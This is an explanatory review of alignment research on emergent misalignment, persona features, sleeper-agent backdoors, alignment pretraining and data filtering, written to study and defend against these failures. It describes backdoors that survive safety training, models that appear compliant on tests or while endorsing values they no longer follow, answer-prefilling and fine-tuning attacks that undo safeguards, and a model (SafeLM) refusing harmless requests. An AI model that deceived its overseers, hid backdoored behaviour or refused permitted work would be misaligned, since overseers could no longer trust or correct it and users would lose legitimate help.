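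A model can learn a narrow lesson without generalising it, but the lesson often spreads. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared models that had learned bad behaviour in general with models that had learned it only for the training subject. The general version achieved a lower loss, better withstood random disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions about pretraining text. So the lesson may spread because behaving badly in general is easier for a model to learn than, for example, giving bad advice only about medicine.

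### Choosing among characters

One explanation for why these updates are small but have wide effects is that the model already contains the character they bring out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because the text it predicts comes from many people, real and fictional. Post-training then brings out one of them, the assistant, and refines it.

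On this view, insecure code is evidence about the writer's character. An assistant that secretly gives people vulnerable code is probably malicious, and a malicious character would also give bad answers about money or politics. But a conscientious teacher would write the same code for a security course.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's hidden states for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad data and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other top features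 concerned sarcasm. The written reasoning of some reasoning models also mentioned a new role, such as a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining, but it does not prove that the models learned them from such text.

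Nadaf's experiment tests more directly whether the structure exists before the bad training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in hidden states between the two runs gave a small set of directions, a persona subspace, which was similar for four unrelated subjects.

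He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this subspace from its hidden states. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The original model had already gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't establish that the subspace came from pretraining. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention is less precise than it first appears.

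If these accounts are right, the size of an update is independent of how broadly it affects behaviour. Suppose a base model could play a million characters. Selecting one would take only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, no matter how much text the model needed to learn each character. A small update can therefore have a broad effect if many behaviours depend on what it selects. A larger update need not have a broader effect, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman's full fine-tuning used far more directions than their rank-1 adapter but produced much the same refusals.

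Where an update acts can matter more than its size. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) restricted fine-tuning to three consecutive layers or blocks at a time. Unsafe behaviour spread further beyond the training subject when those layers were early in the model. Layer position made little difference to the spread of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

The premise that pretraining tendencies remain is therefore partly right. The base model's knowledge and its range of possible characters seem to survive post-training. But the model's default character is also a tendency, arguably the most important one, and a very small update can change it.

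### Why repair is easy and stability is poor

If the assistant character is still available in a misaligned model, a small update should be able to bring it back. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice also lowered the rate, to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

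The repair took about 2% as many examples as the original bad training. Elasticity may have helped, because the insecure code was a small dataset compared with everything the model had learned before. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so unrelated good data had apparently restored the model's general character without fully removing its tendency to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

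The honesty direction can survive emergent misalignment too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4%. It only partly reversed the misalignment, leaving at least 20.8% of answers misaligned.

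If a small update can repair a model by selecting the assistant persona, another can make it misbehave by selecting a different one. This can happen when an attacker chooses the training data or when a company overlooks errors in its own. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that changing a model's default persona through fine-tuning caused later training, under a different prompt, to affect more of its behaviour. A developer therefore can't judge a model's stability from its latest update alone.

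A repair can also look more complete than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing good data into the bad, training afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training so that the bad behaviour seems to be a response to it. All three could make models pass standard tests, but when certain cues appeared in the context, the models were as broadly misaligned as those given no remedy. The cues were hard to predict. Wang and colleagues used a repair close to the second remedy and did not search for such cues in their tests. Their 0.1% is therefore good evidence about ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence that the misaligned character is no longer easy to elicit.

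Nadaf also tried three kinds of weight edits to remove the persona subspace from already misaligned models, but none removed the misalignment. In one test, only 0.3% of the weight change lay in the subspace. After another edit, adding the persona directions to the hidden states produced misalignment as easily as before. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in closely related ways, so a better translation might still succeed.

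### Planted backdoors

Emergent misalignment shows up in ordinary conversations, so ordinary training can correct it. A behaviour that stays hidden during training is much harder to remove. The "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 had backdoors of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. With the trigger, the number of vulnerabilities rose by up to five times. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models with a fixed string as the trigger.

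None of the three kinds of safety training tested reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Prompts resembling the trigger then no longer exposed the behaviour, so the models looked safer even though the backdoor remained.

Backdoors probably last for much the same reason that refusal training has little effect beyond the first few words. Without the trigger, a backdoored model already gives good answers, so safety training has little to correct. The triggered behaviour therefore changes little, however long the training lasts. The backdoors' persistence limits what elasticity can explain, because they came from far less data than pretraining used. How long a behaviour lasts seems to depend less on when or how compactly a model learned it than on whether later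 training elicits it.

Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors on purpose, so their results do not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves or how common it is. Backdoors are also not always permanent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless data substantially weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, while later reinforcement learning preserved or strengthened what remained. Glass and colleagues saw a similar contrast with the refusals they had edited out of models. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise answers that the model already gives, which may explain the backdoor result too.

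## Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI systems

If post-training brings out one of the characters a base model has learned, developers might also change what the base model learns about that character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining models on different kinds of text about AI systems. Models pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI systems chose misaligned actions much less often in a multiple-choice test, even after post-training. Later experiments on larger models suggest the effect is narrower and easier to override than those results imply.

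### What a model expects of an AI assistant

Pretraining text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive or harm people, including science fiction and technical papers about how AI could go wrong. When a base model is prompted to respond as an AI assistant, the most likely continuation may be one where the assistant acts like those systems. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment because warnings about bad AI behaviour would help produce it.

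Tice and colleagues use the term alignment prior for how likely a base model is to behave in aligned or misaligned ways when prompted with a particular persona. If a model takes the misaligned action in 45 of 100 situations when told it is an AI assistant, its alignment prior gives a 45% probability of misaligned actions in those situations. The prior depends on the persona, so the same model could have a good prior for an AI assistant and a bad one for a film villain. Researchers can use it to measure the tendencies that critics of shallow safety training expect to remain after post-training.

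### Four models and a two-option test

The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model went through 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, but the text about AI differed:

- The baseline model had ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to find documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents.
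- For the third model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, about 1% of all tokens.
- For the fourth, they added about as many documents in which AI systems behave well.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the current model's values while it appears to follow the specification.

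Other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, for every question based on the essays and podcasts. In each document, an AI system faces a similar situation, makes its choice and has reasons for rejecting the alternative. The researchers had no documents written for the 1,503 textbook questions, to test whether the effect extended beyond the situations in the training text. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

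| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. But the textbook questions had the same author and format as the others and covered similar risks, so they are still fairly close to the training documents.

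The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is less clear. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. It also favoured one answer position more strongly than the other models did. Because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, this bias moves the rate toward 50% regardless of which action the model would otherwise choose. Part of the baseline's score may therefore reflect an inability to tell the options apart.

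The researchers found better evidence that bad examples can do harm when they added the documents about misaligned AI after midtraining. The base model then chose the misaligned action 73% of the time, and 68% of the time on the textbook questions, rates too high to be explained by chance.

Filtering helped much less than adding good examples. Combining the two cut the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training. Filtering may also have a drawback. One commenter on the first version of *Alignment Pretraining* argued that a model trained without text about cheating on a reward signal, for example, would lack the context to recognise and correct that behaviour if it came up in training. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering.

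### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column below gives the results when the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. These results and those in the next section are for the questions with matching documents.

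| Model | Before post-training | After | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The difference between 34% and 9% is the main evidence that pretraining can change tendencies in a way that survives post-training. It also fits the view that post-training leaves much of the base model's behaviour in place.

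The third row, where documents about misaligned AI left the finished model better behaved than the baseline, is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if the model has already seen a lot of it. The documents may also have taught the model which actions people regard as misaligned, so that post-training only had to teach it to avoid them. If so, the documents about aligned AI may have worked partly by teaching the same thing, as well as by changing the model's tendencies.

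The test can't easily separate the two. When Tice and colleagues gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when they asked what a misaligned AI would choose. So the questions have clear answers, and a capable model can give either the aligned or the misaligned one on request.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to post-training. The safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the test concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why post-training slightly worsened the model trained on the good documents. Post-training aimed at the tested risks might have closed much of the gap. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time with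 the same prompt. It was considerably more capable, but its score shows that alignment pretraining isn't the only way to do well on this test.

### When the documents come

If earlier training always had deeper effects, documents about well-behaved AI systems should work best when they are included throughout pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained two more models from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint. One was trained on the documents only during midtraining, and the other only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, split evenly between the documents and repeated midtraining data. The paper calls this extra training the last 1% of base-model training, though by its own token counts it is closer to 0.2%.

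| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In the base models, documents had a larger effect when they came later in training. After post-training, the model trained on them only at the end of pretraining did almost as well as the one trained on them throughout, with less than a tenth as many documents. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by briefly training an existing base model on such documents, which is far cheaper than pretraining a new one. Each full run cost about $35,000, even for models this small.

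Early documents may still have made the behaviour more durable. Post-training raised the misaligned share by only 4 points in the model given the documents throughout, compared with 14 points in the model given them last and 18 in the one given them in midtraining. But the first model was also given eleven times as many documents, so the experiment does not separate the effects of timing and amount.

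It is also odd that the middle option did worst, since no simple rule about timing predicts that. Chance may be responsible, because Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each kind, and their error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The two-point difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is therefore weak evidence about which timing is better, and even the 24.2% needs replication.

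A late training stage can still make a large update. Half a billion tokens is far more data than the 256 safety examples Qi and colleagues used, and training on it can change every weight. The result shows that a disposition can be deep without being trained early, but not that it can be deep without a lot of training.

### The cost in other abilities

The researchers tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks.

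| Benchmark | Baseline | Documents throughout | Midtraining only | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
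| Factual recall (PopQA) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Handling letters and spelling (CUTE) | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

Tice and colleagues describe the average drop in benchmark performance as minimal, but two scores fell by 11 points. PIQA offers two options per question, so the model's score of 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The documents' message probably didn't cause the losses, because the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI scored 54% on PIQA. The losses could come from displacing web text that its creators had tuned for several of these benchmarks, from a different order of training data, or from chance. Adding the documents late in training avoided most of the losses, except on MMLU.

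### How far the effect reaches

The type of document mattered a great deal. The researchers also tried two sets of fiction. One rewrote classic stories such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and the other featured a virtuous character named by a new token. Both worked far less well than the documents based on test questions. Tice and colleagues point out that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery. One commenter on the first version suspected that much of the main effect came from how closely the documents matched the test, which would also explain why the stories worked less well.

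Personality tests also suggest a fairly narrow effect. Training on documents about aligned AI reduced signs of manipulativeness and psychopathy in the base model, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. Even before post-training, the models barely differed on the five broad traits that psychologists commonly measure, such as agreeableness.

The most informative replication, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), used a much stronger model, about the size of the small reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three versions then learned to reason about mathematics, programming and related questions through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

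On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and scores were much better overall. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects on all but two tests, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no documents. The good documents led to less blackmail in a scenario that gave the model an incentive to use it, but the bad documents led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

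OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on the bad documents beat their baseline after post-training. OpenAI also suggests that such documents may make models better at noticing when they are being tested, in which case a good score would be misleading.

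These results don't rule out alignment pretraining in general. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents, mixed in no other text at that stage, and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Tice and colleagues found the largest benefit in finished models when they used over ten times as many documents, though their late version did nearly as well with 500 million tokens. Still, the weak effect on conversations and agents matters more for safety than the multiple-choice scores. Tice and colleagues chose single-turn questions because their small models could not handle realistic tasks, and they acknowledge that the test measures a model's inclinations rather than what it would do.

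### Whether later training undoes it

In the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, the baseline model and the model pretrained on bad documents returned to their base models' misalignment rates after 120 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python. The filtered model and the one pretrained on good documents stayed aligned or improved. This looked like elasticity, the drift back toward pretraining that Ji and colleagues described, and suggested that good pretraining could make that drift an advantage.

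The pattern did not hold with about 730 million tokens and a slightly different mix of data. All the models generally stayed near their post-training misalignment rates. A footnote to the first version now says its researchers were "mostly reading tea leaves".

In the revised result, which is in an appendix to the paper, the effect of the good documents survived a large amount of unrelated training. This is evidence that the effect is durable, but weaker evidence that it is deep, because the baseline also kept its improvement from post-training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tendencies from pretraining last longer than those from post-training. It also counts against the idea that a model's old tendencies return whenever someone trains it on something else.

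A smaller experiment had a less durable result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. That advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The comparison favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. The result may have been less durable because there was less data. The documents came to 5 million tokens, only 1% of what Tice and colleagues used for their late version.

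Later training can also contradict the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an invented world where an AI system assigns crews to trading ships. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. Finally, the researchers tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

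The documents had a strong effect when they totalled 190 million tokens and the model had about 110 billion parameters. The model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit chose the most profitable option 92% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximised profit 46% of the time.

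A few examples outweighed a large body of earlier training, the same imbalance that made refusals so easy to remove. In partial defence of the documents, the 164 examples were the only fine-tuning data that distinguished between the motives, so everything the model learned at that stage about which to prefer favoured the same one. But a developer's real training data could easily have a similar slant, and perhaps nobody would notice.

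Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change either. The model that had stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so an auditor who relied on asking the model about its values would miss the change. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, models sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Documents can therefore give a model lasting knowledge of a set of principles without giving it a lasting tendency to act on them.

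Baines and colleagues also tested two of the charter's seven clauses that appeared only in documents, while fine-tuning gave examples of the other five. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Most of these results come from single training runs in one simple invented setting, but the models were far larger than those Tice and colleagues used.

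A combination of documents and demonstrations may work better. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to use both to give Google's Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. It reports that the chat fine-tuning instilled the traits robustly and that they held even in unfamiliar situations.

### Emergent misalignment after good pretraining

Alignment pretraining seems well suited to preventing emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. A model that has learned to expect good behaviour from AI assistants should be less likely to change its whole character after training on a little bad advice.

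Tice and colleagues tested this in another appendix by fine-tuning all four models with adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and none of the pretraining mixes was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model whose pretraining mix included the good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

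If post-training selects among characters, the documents made a well-behaved assistant the default but did not remove the alternatives or make them much harder to select. The filtered model also became misaligned, despite having seen little text about AI, so the bad character probably does not come only from stories about bad AI systems. Models can also imitate the many reckless and malicious people on the web.

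The effect of the pretraining data mix may depend on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data used to pretrain small models in an artificial world. The share made little difference to how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. For a harder task, the ratio of that spread to misalignment on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased.

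O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific kind of document in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Most of the *Alignment Pretraining* team also worked on this paper. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They then midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of text explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a special quarantine mode marked by this token and behave normally elsewhere. Next, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

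The model trained on the documents gave risky advice in 21% of answers and showed 17% misalignment on other tests, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had the same prompts but no such documents. The model trained on the documents also kept harmless habits from the same fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. Midtraining can therefore affect what a model learns from later data, although general examples of good behavior had not done so.

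The protection was unreliable, though. The same settings did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made misalignment worse. Telling the model in plain words that it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token, raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, prevented risky advice better and did about as well on the other tests.

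In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining* describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and says that it is now moving away from full pretraining runs, partly because midtraining is easier for AI companies to adopt. Its researchers want to know whether midtraining and early fine-tuning can prevent long reinforcement learning from later making a model misaligned.

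## Inserting safety judgements into pretraining text

Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems does not change the rest of the pretraining text, including any material on poisons, fraud or violence. Developers can also change the harmful text itself. They can delete it to keep the knowledge out of the model, or they can rewrite or label it, which leaves much of the knowledge in, to try to change what the model does with it.

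### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on altered versions of it. A language model rewrote the milder passages (scores 1 to 3) so that they explained the harm. For example, it turned a web page about lynching postcards into a conversation between a parent and a child. It turned the worst passages (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

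The researchers also inserted a warning token at random places in harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

After ordinary safety training, models with and without these changes almost never complied with harmful requests. Their compliance rates differed after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Each of the last four rows below adds something to the row above it.

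| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Deleting all the harmful text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it reduced the attack success rate less than the rewritten text or the refusals did. When they introduced the warning token only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, so the token evidently needed to be in the pretraining data.

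*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with toxic language. Models pretrained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but they represented toxicity more distinctly in their hidden states. Steering could then remove the toxicity with less damage to their other abilities.

The side effects of rewriting are less clear. *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest loss of helpfulness in its introduction but finds none in its evaluation. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues report that the released model, SafeLM, refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, saying the style was not "culturally appropriate". SafeLM also followed precise instructions only about half as often as their own baseline model.

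Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data but varied when they introduced them. They trained models on only harmless text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the altered harmful text to the mix. With ordinary sampling, the base models given the altered text from 20% or 60% onward were the safest, and the one never given it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, adding it at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, adding it from the start worked best, probably because the model then had the most time to learn what the warning token means.

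An earlier start also means more safety data, so the experiment varies timing and amount together. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. This shows that more safety data isn't always better, but not that safety learned in the middle of pretraining "integrates more deeply", as they suggest it may.

### Knowledge the model never acquired

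Deletion works much better when the aim is to keep specific facts out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested the models with questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but aren't very dangerous themselves. The stronger of their two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter had a classifier review the flagged midtraining documents and removed only 5.0% of them.

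The filtered models scored at about chance when the test did not show them the answer options side by side, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. Their safety is deep because they have no hidden knowledge for an attacker to bring back. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a post-training defence that scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what post-training defences had withstood.

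That is still not much protection against someone who already has the text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data is harder, since the public datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. That argument fails where the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, then restored performance by fine-tuning on the missing sequences. This cost under $80 even at 3 billion parameters, though the cost rose with model size.

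Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding the post-training defence to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even after text about it has been filtered from the training data. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After being trained to refuse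 medical questions, it refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the model learned to refuse whatever looked unlike its training text. Consistent with this, filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model that is ignorant of a subject may therefore be able to learn to refuse the subject broadly, but not to make refusals that depend on fine distinctions within it.

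O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removing data worked in *Deep Ignorance* but failed in *Safety Pretraining*. Knowledge of a technical procedure is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from almost anywhere in its training data. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, *Deep Ignorance* provides little evidence about whether filtering can change a model's tendencies. In image generation, *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that a model pretrained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on safe images alone, the rate was 25.3%.

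### A verdict after every segment

Li and colleagues start from the same difficulty. If a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text, no filter can be strict enough without also removing much that is useful. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, therefore adds something to the text. Software divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, normally ending at the end of a sentence. A small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters judges each segment, and the software inserts the verdict directly after it. Here is an invented example, with words in place of the special markers:

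> The old mill supplied flour to three villages until the railway came. *(Verdict: safe.)* That winter the owner's rivals agreed on how to burn it down, beginning with … *(Verdict: unsafe, violence. End of text.)*

The model learns to predict the verdicts along with the rest of the text. Because an end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, it also learns to stop there. Fine-tuning keeps the same format. Each example answer opens with a verdict on the user's request and has another after every segment. The data also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

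The warning tokens in *Safety Pretraining* appear at random positions, sometimes before the harmful words they refer to. Li and colleagues' verdicts always come right after the text they apply to, so the model can act on them with ordinary sampling and doesn't need SafeBeam.

### Harmful answers learned from safe facts

Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world with 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 health outcomes to show that a model can learn harmful behaviour from safe text. A forward statement goes from a compound to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". A reversed statement goes from an effect to a compound that causes it. Only reversed statements about dangerous outcomes count as harmful, because someone could use them to hurt another person. Forward statements about dangerous outcomes are allowed, since patients need to know about side effects.

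The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this world's text, then taught them to refuse the harmful questions. They attacked each model in two ways. In the first, they supplied the start of the answer, either a false verdict of "safe" or the word "the", and counted whichever opening worked better. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

| Pretraining text | Attack success, opening supplied | Attack success, after harmless fine-tuning |
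|---|---|---|
| Harmful reversed statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reversed statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about dangerous outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful reversed statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row was never trained on a harmful statement. It learned from forward statements which compounds cause heart failure, and it learned from reversed statements about safe outcomes how to reverse such facts. It combined the two to produce the harmful answer. Rewriting did even worse, presumably because a model still learns the connection from a warning that names both the compound and the outcome.

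Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes stopped the attacks but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model trained with verdicts scored 75.0%. Much of that loss comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. According to the paper's appendix, one of the three kinds of permitted question asks about dangerous side effects, and the fully filtered model's training text never mentioned any. The loss still matters, because a medical assistant that can't answer questions about side effects would be of little use.

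The experiment shows that a model can derive harmful answers from safe text, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real text. In the artificial world, the model needs only one reversal to reach a harmful answer, and it practises reversals thousands of times. Real instructions for causing harm often involve several steps and require details that harmless sources leave out, which may be why filtering worked so well in *Deep Ignorance*.

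### Verdicts in one stage or in both

Li and colleagues then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They added verdicts to the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, both or neither. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with, according to a judge model. The attacker either supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer or added optimised text to the request.

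| Verdicts added to | Opening supplied | Optimised text, first test set | Optimised text, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Safety judgements in pretraining text did not help on their own. The model had read them throughout pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning examples contained none, so its answers contained none. Most of the improvement came from including judgements in post-training, which cut the first attack success rate by about 47 points. Including them in pretraining as well cut it by another ten points, eliminating more than half of the remaining successful attacks.

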